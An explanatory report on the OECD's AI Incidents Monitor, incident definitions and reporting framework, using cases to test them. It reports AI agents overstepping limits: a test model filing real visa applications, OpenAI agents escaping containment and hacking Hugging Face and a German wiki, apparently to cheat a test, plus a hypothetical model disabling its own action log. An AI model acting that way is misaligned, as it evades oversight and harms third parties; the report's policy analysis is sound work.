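# The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, its common reporting framework, and what companies disclose about incidents in Hiroshima reports

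## What the OECD counts as an AI incident, and the three instruments that record them

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that compares countries' policies and drafts common standards for them. Since 2023 it has built three instruments that deal with harm from artificial intelligence. The AI Incidents Monitor (AIM), now called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, is a public database of events reported in the news in which an AI system caused harm or could have done so. The common reporting framework lists 29 criteria for describing one such event, whoever reports it. The Hiroshima reports cover companies' general practices rather than particular events. They contain voluntary answers to a questionnaire about how each company manages the risks of advanced AI, including what it does when something goes wrong.

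The monitor and the framework both come from an expert group on AI incidents that the OECD set up in January 2023, with co-chairs from the European Commission, the US government and a Slovenian research institute. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes the group's conceptual work, which is to define and classify AI incidents and design a single way of reporting them, and its applied work, which is to track real events through AIM. On its *AI Incidents* page, the OECD calls the monitor a "reality check" on whether the definitions work in practice.

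The Hiroshima reports grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, launched in May 2023. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct of 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI (OECD, 2024). The G7 has no permanent staff to check whether organisations follow the code. In 2024 it asked the OECD to develop a way to monitor this, according to the Italian presidency's summary in *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024).

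### The definitions and the grades of severity

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) distinguishes harm that has happened from harm that might happen, and uses a separate term for each. The OECD had reviewed more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks and found that their definitions were based on actual harm, potential harm or both.

An AI incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of at least one AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

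- (a) injury to people or damage to their health, whether to one person or to a group;
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, labour rights or intellectual property;
- (d) harm to property, to communities or to the environment.

An AI hazard is defined in the same way as an AI incident, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" an incident. The term "AI system" is broad too. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines it as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings.

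The four kinds of harm are also broader than they look. Perset and Aranda clarify that (a) includes psychological harm, (c) includes hate speech, disinformation and damage to a person's reputation, and (d) includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation, as harm to property. Harm to an election counts as (b) in countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure and as (d) everywhere else. The definition includes "development" because a system can do harm before anyone uses it, for instance if its developer infringes copyright in training it. "Use" includes misuse, deliberate or not.

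Three further grades mark severity:

| Grade | Has harm occurred? | What puts an event in this grade |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | No | It could plausibly lead to any of the four harms |
| Serious hazard | No | It could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |
| Incident | Yes | Any of the four harms, with no minimum |
| Serious incident | Yes | A death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious violation of rights; serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
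| Disaster | Yes | A serious incident that disrupts the working of a community or society and may exceed its own means of coping |

Every disaster is also a serious incident, and every serious incident is also an incident. The threshold for an incident is very low. Under the definition as written, a chatbot whose wrong advice costs one customer twenty euros has caused an AI incident.

A disruption must be "irreversible" to make an incident serious. If an AI fault blacks out a region for two days and engineers then restore the power, the disruption alone doesn't make the incident serious, however many people it affected. If a patient on a home ventilator dies during the blackout, the incident is serious under (a). The disaster grade depends on the victims' ability to cope as well as on the damage, because a flood that a rich city can handle may overwhelm a small town. This grade has already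 entered policy debate. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) quotes Nick Moës, head of the policy organisation The Future Society, who warned in December 2025 that little time might remain to prevent a disaster in the OECD's sense.

### Four invented cases

If a hospital program that suggests drug doses misplaces a decimal point and proposes ten times the right amount, but a nurse notices and gives the correct dose, the event is a hazard, because Perset and Aranda explicitly include near misses in that category. If the nurse had missed the error, it would have caused an incident, or a serious incident if the patient died. The software makes the same error in all three cases. The classification depends on what happens afterwards, so a count of incidents doesn't directly measure how badly AI systems perform.

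For example, a letting agency might score applicants with a screening program that confuses two people who share a name and gives a family with a clean record a bad score. The agent is free to overrule the score but rejects the family, who then pay for a hotel for two months. Although the agent made the decision, the program led indirectly to a financial loss, which is enough for an incident under (d).

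In a third case, the police in some country film a peaceful march, run face recognition over the footage and keep a list of everyone the system identifies. The country's law allows all of this. Kind (c) covers either a violation of human rights or a breach of the applicable law. A government can violate human rights while obeying its own laws, so anyone who thinks the list violates the marchers' right to privacy should call this an incident. The matching clause in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, covers only breaches of law, so it excludes uses that Union law permits.

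In the last case, a developer tests a model on a sealed computer by asking it to make a program run faster, and the model switches off the log that records its own actions. Nothing outside the test changes, so there is no harm and therefore no incident. Whether there is a hazard depends on whether one considers only the event or also the model's tendency to act this way. The event could hardly have hurt anybody, because the computer was sealed, but a model with this tendency could hurt people once it is in use. The definition supports considering the tendency too, since it covers circumstances as well as events, and Perset and Aranda allow for hazards at any stage of a system's life, including training.

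Real events in 2026 have been less clear-cut than this, because some tests were not isolated from real systems. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. This looks like a hazard, because the department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems.

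The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is harder to classify. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked the platform. The OECD counts any financial harm to an organisation, so the break-in was an incident if it cost Hugging Face any money, and cleaning up after intruders nearly always does. EU law sets a higher threshold, and commentators disagree about whether the break-in met it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that nobody died or was injured, and that the hack did no serious damage to property, infrastructure or rights, so the EU's term "serious incident" arguably doesn't cover it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) holds that OpenAI did have to report this incident but that companies may not have to report the next one. OpenAI did report it, but the EU's AI Office found the disclosure insufficient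 and opened an investigation. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published on the OECD's AI site, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé call such escapes "recent incidents" and link the phrase to an AIM record, though they write for themselves and not for the OECD.

### Where "plausibly" and "indirectly" leave room

The word "plausibly" has no probability attached to it. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) makes a practical objection to the word. Staff on duty at an AI company may be unable to tell whether one odd event could plausibly lead to something grave, especially if the danger lies in a water system and nobody on the shift understands such systems. The paper argues for criteria that staff can apply as a procedure. Such criteria seem right for a duty to report within hours, but they matter less for a public database,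 whose editors can wait and look things up.

"Hazard" is also a broad term. Perset and Aranda count AI-related risks as hazards when they could lead to incidents, which makes it hard to say what isn't a hazard. This breadth affects the monitor. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that AIM has picked up accounts of potential vulnerabilities and stories about general patterns, which don't describe any discrete incident.

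The word "indirectly" is hard to apply because the OECD sets no limit on the length of the causal chain. The EU AI Act uses the same phrase, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) offers one jurisdiction's reading of it. Under the draft, an AI system's failure counts as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. The draft's examples include a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis after a faulty analysis of a scan, a bank that refuses a loan because of a wrong credit score, and an employer who sees only the applicants that a biased program let through. The letting agency case would easily meet this test.

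But the draft then narrows the phrase in a way the OECD does not. It leaves out harm that results from users' wrong and unexpected use of a system, beyond the misuse a provider could reasonably foresee. Compare a case from the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*: a woman lost 830,000 euros to fraudsters who used AI-generated images and videos to pose as Brad Pitt. For the OECD this is a plain example of what incident reporting is for, because misuse is a kind of use. On the Commission's reading one would first have to argue about whether the provider could have foreseen it. (The draft concerns only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so the comparison is one of principle.)

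Researchers who use the OECD's definition add their own rules. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examines 1,901 incidents, keeps an AIM event only if an AI system contributed to the harm, and excludes spyware, ordinary malware and general IT failures unless AI is part of how they work. The OECD's phrase "series of events" leaves open where an incident ends, so the paper counts one continuous episode as one incident and includes any later lawsuits, fines and recalls in it.

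### Why the OECD left the scope to each jurisdiction

Perset and Aranda say that each jurisdiction should determine which incidents and hazards it wants to address, and what counts as serious. They want definitions that different countries' systems can share, and stricter ones would have been harder to share. Kind (c) refers to "the applicable law", which differs from country to country, as does the list of critical infrastructure. Legal duties also depend on these definitions. Under the EU AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a legislature will want to decide for itself which incidents trigger that deadline.

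*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions and shows that they differ a good deal. The AI Incident Database (AIID), run independently by the Responsible AI Collaborative, counts "near harm" as an incident. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires harm that has occurred. California's "critical safety incident" mostly requires death, injury or catastrophe, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, if that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York has adopted California's definition. The nurse's near miss is therefore an incident in the AIID and a hazard for the OECD, but is not reportable under the EU's definition. The model that switched off its log might be reportable in California if the risk were grave enough. Adding up figures from these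 sources would make little sense.

The OECD and the EU have still converged somewhat. The OECD modelled its definition of a serious incident on the draft EU law, and the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) page on the draft guidance names AIM and the common reporting framework as initiatives the EU seeks to align with. The results won't be clear for a while. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the guidance as a draft and gives 2 December 2027 as the date the first rules for high-risk systems apply.

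### The order in which the instruments appeared

The monitor came before the definitions that it now applies:

- **Late 2023.** The OECD released a beta version of AIM, in the same week as its review of how existing frameworks define incidents.
- **May 2024.** The OECD published the definitions of incident and hazard and the grades of severity.
- **7 February 2025.** The OECD (2025) launched the Hiroshima questionnaire, after a pilot with 20 organisations from 10 countries the summer before. The first answers, from 19 companies, appeared that April, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework* page.
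- **28 February 2025.** The OECD published the common reporting framework, in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*.

In May 2026 the OECD (2026) replaced the Hiroshima questionnaire with a shorter version 2.0, meant to attract smaller firms and companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it. The channel for anyone to send AIM a report in the framework's format is still in development.

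## How the AI Incidents Monitor turns news into records

Software builds AIM's records from start to finish. The front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the tool as an "automated media discourse monitor", and the method the OECD has used since November 2024 has no step where a person checks a record.

### From news articles to a record

AIM gets its news from Event Registry, a company that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". Event Registry tags events with concepts, and AIM retrieves only those with an AI-related tag, such as machine learning, self-driving car or facial recognition. This leaves about 1,000 events a day.

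Language models then use the OECD's definitions to sort the events into AI incidents, AI hazards and unrelated events. Their only input at this stage is Event Registry's summary of each event. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, removes events that appear unrelated, and the larger GPT-4o classifies the rest.

The same models then classify the individual articles, and those labels can override the one based on the summary. In the OECD's example, the models class an event as an incident from its summary but class two of its three articles as hazards, so AIM changes the event's label to "hazard". If none of the articles counts as an incident or a hazard, AIM drops the event as unrelated. This step guards against a misleading summary, but the result depends on what most of the journalists chose to write about. If an AI system injures someone, and one newspaper reports the injury while two others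 discuss what such systems might do next, AIM could well label the event a hazard.

Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in fields such as the kind of harm, severity, country and affected groups. OpenAI's models therefore write the record even when the incident is OpenAI's own. The model works from three articles, each from a different outlet, which AIM picks by how highly the outlets rank in their own countries. It writes the record once, when the event enters AIM, so the summary doesn't include facts that emerge later.

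AIM also checks whether a new record belongs with an existing one. It turns each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers built so that texts about similar things get similar lists. It then compares the lists by cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow in space and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

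Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. For lists of two numbers, (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 0.96, and (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. AIM finds the ten existing summaries closest to the new one, then uses o3-mini to check whether any of them describes the same incident. The score alone can't show this, because two separate hacks can have nearly identical summaries.

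The pipeline runs every day on events that are one to four days old, and AIM adds articles to an event for four days after Event Registry first registers it. The OECD chose this window to catch the peak of media coverage, and it warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event.

The OECD says in one place that AIM records about 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it records an average of 30. It doesn't explain the difference. AIM's total rose from about 13,664 records at the end of February 2026 to about 19,438 on 27 November, which suggests a rate of roughly 21 a day, though some of the added records may be of older events.

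It is also unclear how often the labels are right. The OECD's *Event Registry data* page gives test results for the classifiers that AIM used before November 2024. They scored 90 out of 100 at detecting incidents on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. They scored 76 for the level of harm, 67 for who was harmed and only 57 for the type of harm. Even the 90 may overstate how well they detected incidents in practice, because the test set had 245 incidents and 94 non-incidents, while non-incidents are the vast majority of real AI news. The OECD is now relabelling the older records with the language models, but its methodology page gives no accuracy figures for these models.

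### One break-in, eleven records

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a hard test for this pipeline because the facts came out over months. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had accessed some of the company's internal data and credentials, but it didn't name OpenAI. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had done this during an evaluation.

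AIM has at least eleven records that touch on the break-in. Six of them describe the same attack:

- *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), dated 20 July, has no mention of OpenAI.
- *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* adds that the models wanted to cheat on a cybersecurity test.
- *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* gives the dates of the attack as 11 to 13 July and adds that the FBI became involved.
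- *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* gives the date as 22 July.
- *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* adds four more platforms.
- *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* adds a customer of another technology company.

The reports of further victims are new information, but they concern the same hacking spree, so a careful editor would keep all six together.

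Four other records cover later developments. *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* covers OpenAI's wider investigation, and *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* covers the discovery that the agents had been exchanging hacking techniques for months. *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) covers an inquiry by the state of Alabama. It also merges escapes of models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic into one record, which is the opposite error to duplication. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) covers an EU investigation and the agents' takeover of a German programming site, where they posted over 18,000 messages. The takeover harmed a different victim, so it arguably deserves its own record.

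The remaining record, *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026), attributes the incident to a trial of a mode that lets OpenAI's coding tool run for days without supervision. It may be a seventh account of the same break-in, but with a different cause.

The four-day window explains some of the splitting. It closed on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and OpenAI made its announcement on 21 July, so articles about the announcement came too late to join the first record. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* predicts that this will happen often, since articles about an incident can appear months or even years after it. But the window doesn't seem to explain why AIM kept the "Skynet Day" record separate from the record of OpenAI's announcement. The "Skynet Day" record appears to come from coverage on or soon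 after 22 July, well within four days of that announcement. The grouping step is also supposed to compare each new summary with those already in AIM, whenever they were written, so it must have failed too for most of these records.

A reader who opens only one of the records may misunderstand what happened. The date of 22 July is more than a week too late. According to one summary, the attackers took no customer data, but according to another there was "data exfiltration". AIM's rationale for one record calls the attack a disruption of critical infrastructure, which seems too strong a term for a platform that shares AI models, while other rationales call it harm to property. The OECD record of the wider investigation is the oddest, because its summary reports breaches at Hugging Face and Modal and then adds that no agents left OpenAI's network. The rationale below it classes the event as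 a hazard on the grounds that no harm has occurred.

The AIID has a single entry for the whole affair, *Incident 1604*, with 12 reports attached, including the disclosures by Hugging Face and OpenAI and the later news about other victims. Its editor, Daniel Atherton, dates the incident to 11 July, which he says he inferred from Hugging Face's account. He also keeps a timeline that runs to a technical reconstruction published on 25 September. The AIID gave a separate number to the event in which agents posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites, and linked the two entries.

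This takes a lot of work for each entry. In *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), Atherton counts 109 new incident numbers from February to April 2026, a little over one a day, many of them for older events that the database had missed. *A pragmatic classification framework* gives spring 2026 totals of 1,460 incidents in the AIID, compared with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM. The AIID depends on volunteers to submit reports, and 123 named contributors account for most submissions. AIM needs no volunteers and will pick up many events that they would miss, but the AIID is plainly better for working out what happened in a single case.

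### Export controls and the hazard label

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's advanced models, which restricted access for South Korean agencies and companies that were working with Anthropic on cybersecurity. AIM classes this as a hazard on the grounds that the controls could disrupt AI development, collaboration and "national AI sovereignty" (OECD, *U.S. Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Model Disrupt South Korea's Cybersecurity Collaboration*, 2026).

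The label looks wrong because the danger comes from people not having the system, rather than from its development, use or malfunction, and because a loss of AI sovereignty isn't one of the OECD's four kinds of harm. Weaker cyber defences might one day let an attacker disrupt a Korean power grid, but if that possibility were enough, almost any decision not to supply a useful AI system would be a hazard too, since the system might have prevented some harm.

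The language models also had trouble with an earlier record on the same subject, the OECD's *US Considers Export Controls on Advanced AI Models to Prevent Misuse* (2024). It too is classed as a hazard, but its summary and rationale describe different dangers. The summary says China or Russia might use American models for cyberattacks or bioweapons, which fits the definition of a hazard well. The rationale cites the effect of export restrictions on AI development, which is not a hazard under that definition. The models also labelled articles inconsistently, classing one report of Sam Altman's remarks on AI and the economy as a hazard and other reports of the same remarks as "Complementary Information". They left in an article about online services at a court in Chengdu, although the article-level check is meant to ensure that every article is relevant.

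The methodology page lists three categories, which don't include "Complementary Information" or "Beneficial Use", a label that appears in rationales from November 2026. The models evidently now use a longer list than the OECD has published. Some of the later news about Hugging Face should have gone into a category for updates on past incidents.

AIM's front page on 27 November 2026 listed many more hazards of this loose kind, including a bank's forecast that AI could displace 24 million jobs, a speech by the Pope about military AI, and a warning from Germany's financial regulator that a large cyberattack was imminent. None of these is an event in which an AI system nearly hurt someone. They were included partly because the OECD's definition is broad. AIM can apply the incident label loosely too. When the software company SAP was considering laying off at least 10,000 people, AIM counted that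 as an incident.

### What the counts measure

The OECD's own analysis of AIM's data, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), sorts the media reports into 14 thematic clusters. It finds that some themes have a growing share of the coverage, some have a shrinking share, and some come and go. The themes it tracks include synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health.

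These are shares of coverage, so a theme's share can fall while the number of reports about it rises. If health stories went from 10 out of 100 to 20 out of 400, their share would halve even though their number doubled.

The same arithmetic applies to AIM as a whole. According to its front page, incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Suppose Event Registry finds 1,000 AI events a day and 3% of them, or 30, are incidents or hazards. If AI news doubles and the share falls to 2%, the count rises to 40. If the share stays at 3%, the count doubles to 60 simply because there is more AI news. Booth (2026) reports in *TIME* that the AIID's numbers also grew, by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024.

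Neither the count of incidents nor their share of AI news measures how often AI does harm. Measuring that requires knowing how often people use a system and how many of those uses go wrong, and AI news is a poor substitute for either number. A big product launch, for example, can lower the share by adding other AI news, even if AI does no less harm.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* gives an example of how far the number of AIM records can exceed the number of individual cases. It examines how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when users sought support. Matching AIM records rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

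They then estimated separately, from OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use, that conversations with a harmful response rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations of this kind rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The proportion with a harmful response therefore fell from about 60% to 33%.

The estimate is rough. It assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and the paper's simulation gives only a 59% weight to the conclusion that chatbots became safer per use while more people were exposed. Still, better data would hardly close the gap between three cases and four million conversations. Newspapers never report most of these conversations. The paper argues that because so much harm goes unreported, a database that counts some incidents twice can still give a reasonable lower bound. That seems right for total harm, but the argument is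 little help with trends, since the number of duplicates depends on how long the media cover a story.

AIM records also vary greatly in how many incidents they include. One from November 2026 covers more than 1,000 data breaches in South Korea, while the single break-in at Hugging Face has several records. Some AIID entries also contain hundreds of instances of a harm.

### Harm to workers in the two databases

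A policymaker might care more about finding all the cases on one subject than about totals. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, tested whether one could find all the cases of harm to workers, focusing on the United States and using data from 1 August 2024.

AIM has a filter for affected groups, so Ledford selected "workers" and limited the search to incidents in the United States since January 2023. The search returned 600 incidents with 6,744 news reports. The AIID had no such filter, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents for seven terms such as "hiring", "firing" and "worker death", read the roughly 126 that matched, and kept 57 in which AI had already harmed workers or put them at risk at work.

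AIM's 600 incidents included possible future harms, which Ledford excluded from the AIID set, so the counts do not show that AIM had ten times as much evidence. AIM marked 35% of the worker-related incidents as a "future threat", compared with 25% of all its incidents. In arts and entertainment the figure was 70%. Ledford suspects that the press overrepresents this sector, citing the heavy coverage of the Hollywood strikes.

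AIM's only label for labour incidents, "workers", covered both people whose jobs AI replaces and engineers under pressure to build it. Keyword searches of the AIID were also unreliable. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" concerned labour, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" did. Ledford concludes that neither database is detailed or reliable enough to support policy on protecting workers.

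The AIM half of the study predates the language models and relied on the old classifier for affected groups, which scored 67, so some of the 600 may have had the wrong label. Better models could correct those errors, but they can't make distinctions that AIM has no labels for. In November 2026, the forecast of 24 million lost jobs and the planned layoffs at SAP were both still labelled only "workers".

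### Harm that never makes the news

Some harm is missing from both databases because no journalist ever hears of it. According to *A pragmatic classification framework*, harm reaches a database only if someone notices it, recognises that AI caused it, keeps a record and tells others, and the database then picks up the report. A shocking answer from an American chatbot easily meets these conditions. The paper contrasts this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. Each person loses a little, nobody can afford to sue, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the problem. AIM ranks outlets within their own countries, which makes it less dependent on the American press but doesn't help it find harm that no outlet reported.

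The OECD accepts most of this. It calls the records a likely subset of all incidents and hazards and "a useful starting point" for building evidence. It doesn't verify the news reports, warns that they may contain errors and omissions, and says that including an article doesn't mean endorsing it. These are fair answers to the complaint that AIM is incomplete, but they don't excuse the duplicates and doubtful hazard labels, which come from the OECD's own pipeline.

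The OECD plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities, as well as open submissions. The rulings and decisions would bring in facts that a court or authority has tested, and some cases that the press did not cover. The borrowers in the example would still be missing unless a regulator examined the lender.

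## The common reporting framework: what a report of one incident should contain

The common reporting framework determines what goes into the form that open submissions will need. Perset and colleagues also wrote it for governments that collect reports themselves, so that authorities in different countries can compare them. They want countries to agree on a format before setting up reporting schemes, because changing the schemes afterwards would be costly.

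### From 88 candidates to 29 criteria

The OECD started from four existing sources. Its own framework for classifying AI systems has 37 criteria, AIM had 27, and the OECD's portal of product recalls, which holds notices from 47 jurisdictions, has 16. The AIID uses two taxonomies, with 70 and 18 criteria. These add up to 168 criteria, but the OECD reports only 88 candidate criteria, so it must have merged or dropped many before the selection began.

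It then kept ten of the candidate criteria, including the country, the sector and the affected groups, because they appear in at least three of the four sources. It kept another 19 because they add essential details that those ten miss, such as who is submitting the report and how large the harm was. Three of the four sources are the OECD's own, so the overlap is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks. Choosing the other 19 took judgement, and the paper doesn't explain each choice.

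The criteria fall into eight groups, which the OECD calls dimensions:

| Dimension | Candidates | Kept | What the kept criteria cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | Title, description, link to the AI system, submitter, date, country, evidence, system, organisation |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 | Severity, type and amount of harm, wrongful use |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | Affected groups, human rights, the OECD's AI principles |
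| Economic context | 11 | 4 | Industry, business function, critical infrastructure, breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | Role of the training data |
| AI model | 15 | 3 | Role of the model, usage rights, interaction between AI systems |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 | Task and level of autonomy |
| Other information | 6 | 3 | Actions taken, steps to reproduce the incident, anything else |

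The OECD cut the technical criteria the most, reducing the data and model criteria from 25 candidates to four in total. This suits a form that anyone can fill in, but the reports will probably be better evidence of who was hurt than of why the system failed.

### The seven mandatory criteria

A submitter has to give only seven of the 29 answers: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The rest are optional, including the date, the country, the name of the system and the organisation that developed or deployed it. The OECD made the submitter's details mandatory even though they aren't among the ten criteria that recur across the sources, and left the country optional even though it is one of the ten.

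There is a good case for keeping the list of required fields short. When Hugging Face first disclosed its break-in, it didn't name OpenAI, and it may not have known whose agent had attacked it. A form that required the developer's name would have excluded that report.

Most submitters, however, know the date and the country at least roughly. If a report lacks the date, country, system and organisation, it will be very hard to tell whether it describes the same event as another report. AIM already gets this wrong even with whole news articles to work from. The OECD could require an answer to these questions and accept "unknown". It does let other bodies make more criteria mandatory on their own forms.

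Some answers are free text, while others are tick boxes or lists, which make reports easier to compare. A submitter can choose several grades of severity at once, which looks like a mistake. The same event could then be recorded as both a hazard and an incident, which the OECD's definitions rule out.

### Six links between an AI system and an incident

For the third mandatory criterion, submitters choose from six kinds of link, and they can select more than one.

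Three of the links are direct. The system may be the direct cause, as when a self-driving car misreads a road sign and crashes. It may be a contributing factor, as when a traffic management system adds to congestion during an emergency. Or it may have failed to act, as when fraud detection software misses suspicious payments.

The other three are indirect. "Overreliance and intentional misuse" includes cases where a doctor accepts a wrong treatment that an AI tool suggested, or where someone uses face recognition to watch people without their consent. "Human error" covers mistakes by developers, operators and users, such as training a model on flawed data. The last link is a system's failure to comply with the law when it otherwise works as intended.

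These categories overlap. That matters little for a single report, because submitters can tick several and explain their choice, but it matters more for statistics. The doctor trusted a tool too much, and the person with the cameras abused one. Both cases count under the same heading, although they call for quite different remedies. Anyone who wanted separate totals would have to read the explanations.

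The list also has no good option for the agents that broke into Hugging Face. "Direct cause" comes closest, but the OECD describes it as a malfunction or an erroneous output, and these agents competently did something nobody had asked them to do. A submitter would have to stretch the meaning of "malfunction" or answer under "other".

### The form for one scam

The OECD introduces the framework using the Brad Pitt scam as an example. The table shows how the victim might fill in the form. Asterisks mark the mandatory criteria. In the last column, "known" means the OECD's account contains the answer, "victim" means the victim could supply it, and "judgement" means reasonable people could answer differently. "Developer" means only the developer of the AI tool could supply the answer, apart from the fraudsters.

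| Criterion | Possible answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Title* | Fraudsters use AI images and videos to pose as Brad Pitt | Known |
| 2. Description* | Victim believed she was in contact with the actor and sent growing sums | Known |
| 3. Link to the AI system* | Intentional misuse; perhaps also contributing factor | Judgement |
| 4. Submitter* | Affected stakeholder, with email address | Victim |
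| 5. Date of first known occurrence | Date of the first message or payment | Victim |
| 6. Country | Where she lives | Victim |
| 7. Supporting material* | Images, videos, messages, bank records | Victim |
| 8. System name and version | Unknown | Developer |
| 9. Organisation behind the system | Unknown | Developer |
| 10. Severity* | Incident or serious incident | Judgement |
| 11. Harm type* | Economic and psychological; perhaps reputational | Judgement |
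| 12. Amount of harm | 830,000 euros | Known |
| 13. Unintended or wrongful use | Yes, fraud | Known |
| 14. Affected stakeholders | Consumer or general public | Judgement |
| 15. Impact on human rights | Perhaps none | Judgement |
| 16. AI principles | Perhaps safety and transparency | Judgement |
| 17. Industry | Finance, entertainment or none | Judgement |
| 18. Business function | None that fits | Judgement |
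| 19. Critical infrastructure | No | Known |
| 20. Breadth of deployment | Unknown | Developer |
| 21. Role of training data | Unknown | Developer |
| 22. Role of the model | Unknown | Developer |
| 23. Usage rights | Unknown | Developer |
| 24. Several AI systems interacting | Unknown | Developer |
| 25. Task | Content generation | Known |
| 26. Maximum autonomy | Probably low, since people ran the scam | Judgement |
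| 27. Actions taken | Authorities are trying to recover the money | Known in part |
| 28. Steps to reproduce | Unknown | Developer |
| 29. Additional information | The first requests for money were small | Known |

None of the mandatory answers depends on the developer, so the victim could submit a valid report on her own. But eight of the optional answers do, and they include most of the information needed to stop the next scam of this kind. Even the developer may be unable to help if the fraudsters ran an open model on their own computers.

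Three of the mandatory answers need judgement, and severity is the hardest. The OECD sets no amount at which a financial loss becomes serious. Most people would call the loss of 830,000 euros serious, but they would disagree about a loss of 8,000, and the answer might depend on how much money the victim had. The European Commission's draft guidance on the EU AI Act considers the effect on a person's livelihood. Its only numerical test is whether the damage exceeds 5% of the purchase price, which works for a broken machine but can't be applied to stolen savings because they have no purchase price.

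The industry question is also hard to answer, because the fraudsters targeted a private person rather than a business. One submitter might choose finance because the money moved through banks, and another might choose entertainment because of the actor. A chart of incidents by industry would then depend partly on who filled in the forms.

### What the framework leaves undecided

Perset and colleagues describe the framework as a data format. It creates no duty to report, sets no deadline and requires no investigation. It also gives no guidance on how to prevent or remedy an incident.

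Anyone who wants a working system therefore has many decisions left to make. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, set out seven of them, based on the AI governance literature and on reporting in nine safety-critical industries:

| Decision | Main options | What the OECD framework settles |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or holding someone accountable | Left open, though the paper stresses learning |
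| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Anyone can submit; the recipient is left open |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | All three, if they involve one of the OECD's harms |
| Level of risk | A flaw, a flaw exposed to the outside world, a near miss, or harm | Everything from hazards to disasters |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Left open |
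| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Submitters give an email address; who may see it is left open |
| Action after a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Left open |

The policy goal affects most of the other decisions. Wei and Heim find that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs. An engineer may be happy to describe a near miss so that other companies can avoid a similar one, but much less willing if the report goes to a regulator that can fine the engineer's employer. Wei and Heim suggest that a country that wants both may need two separate systems.

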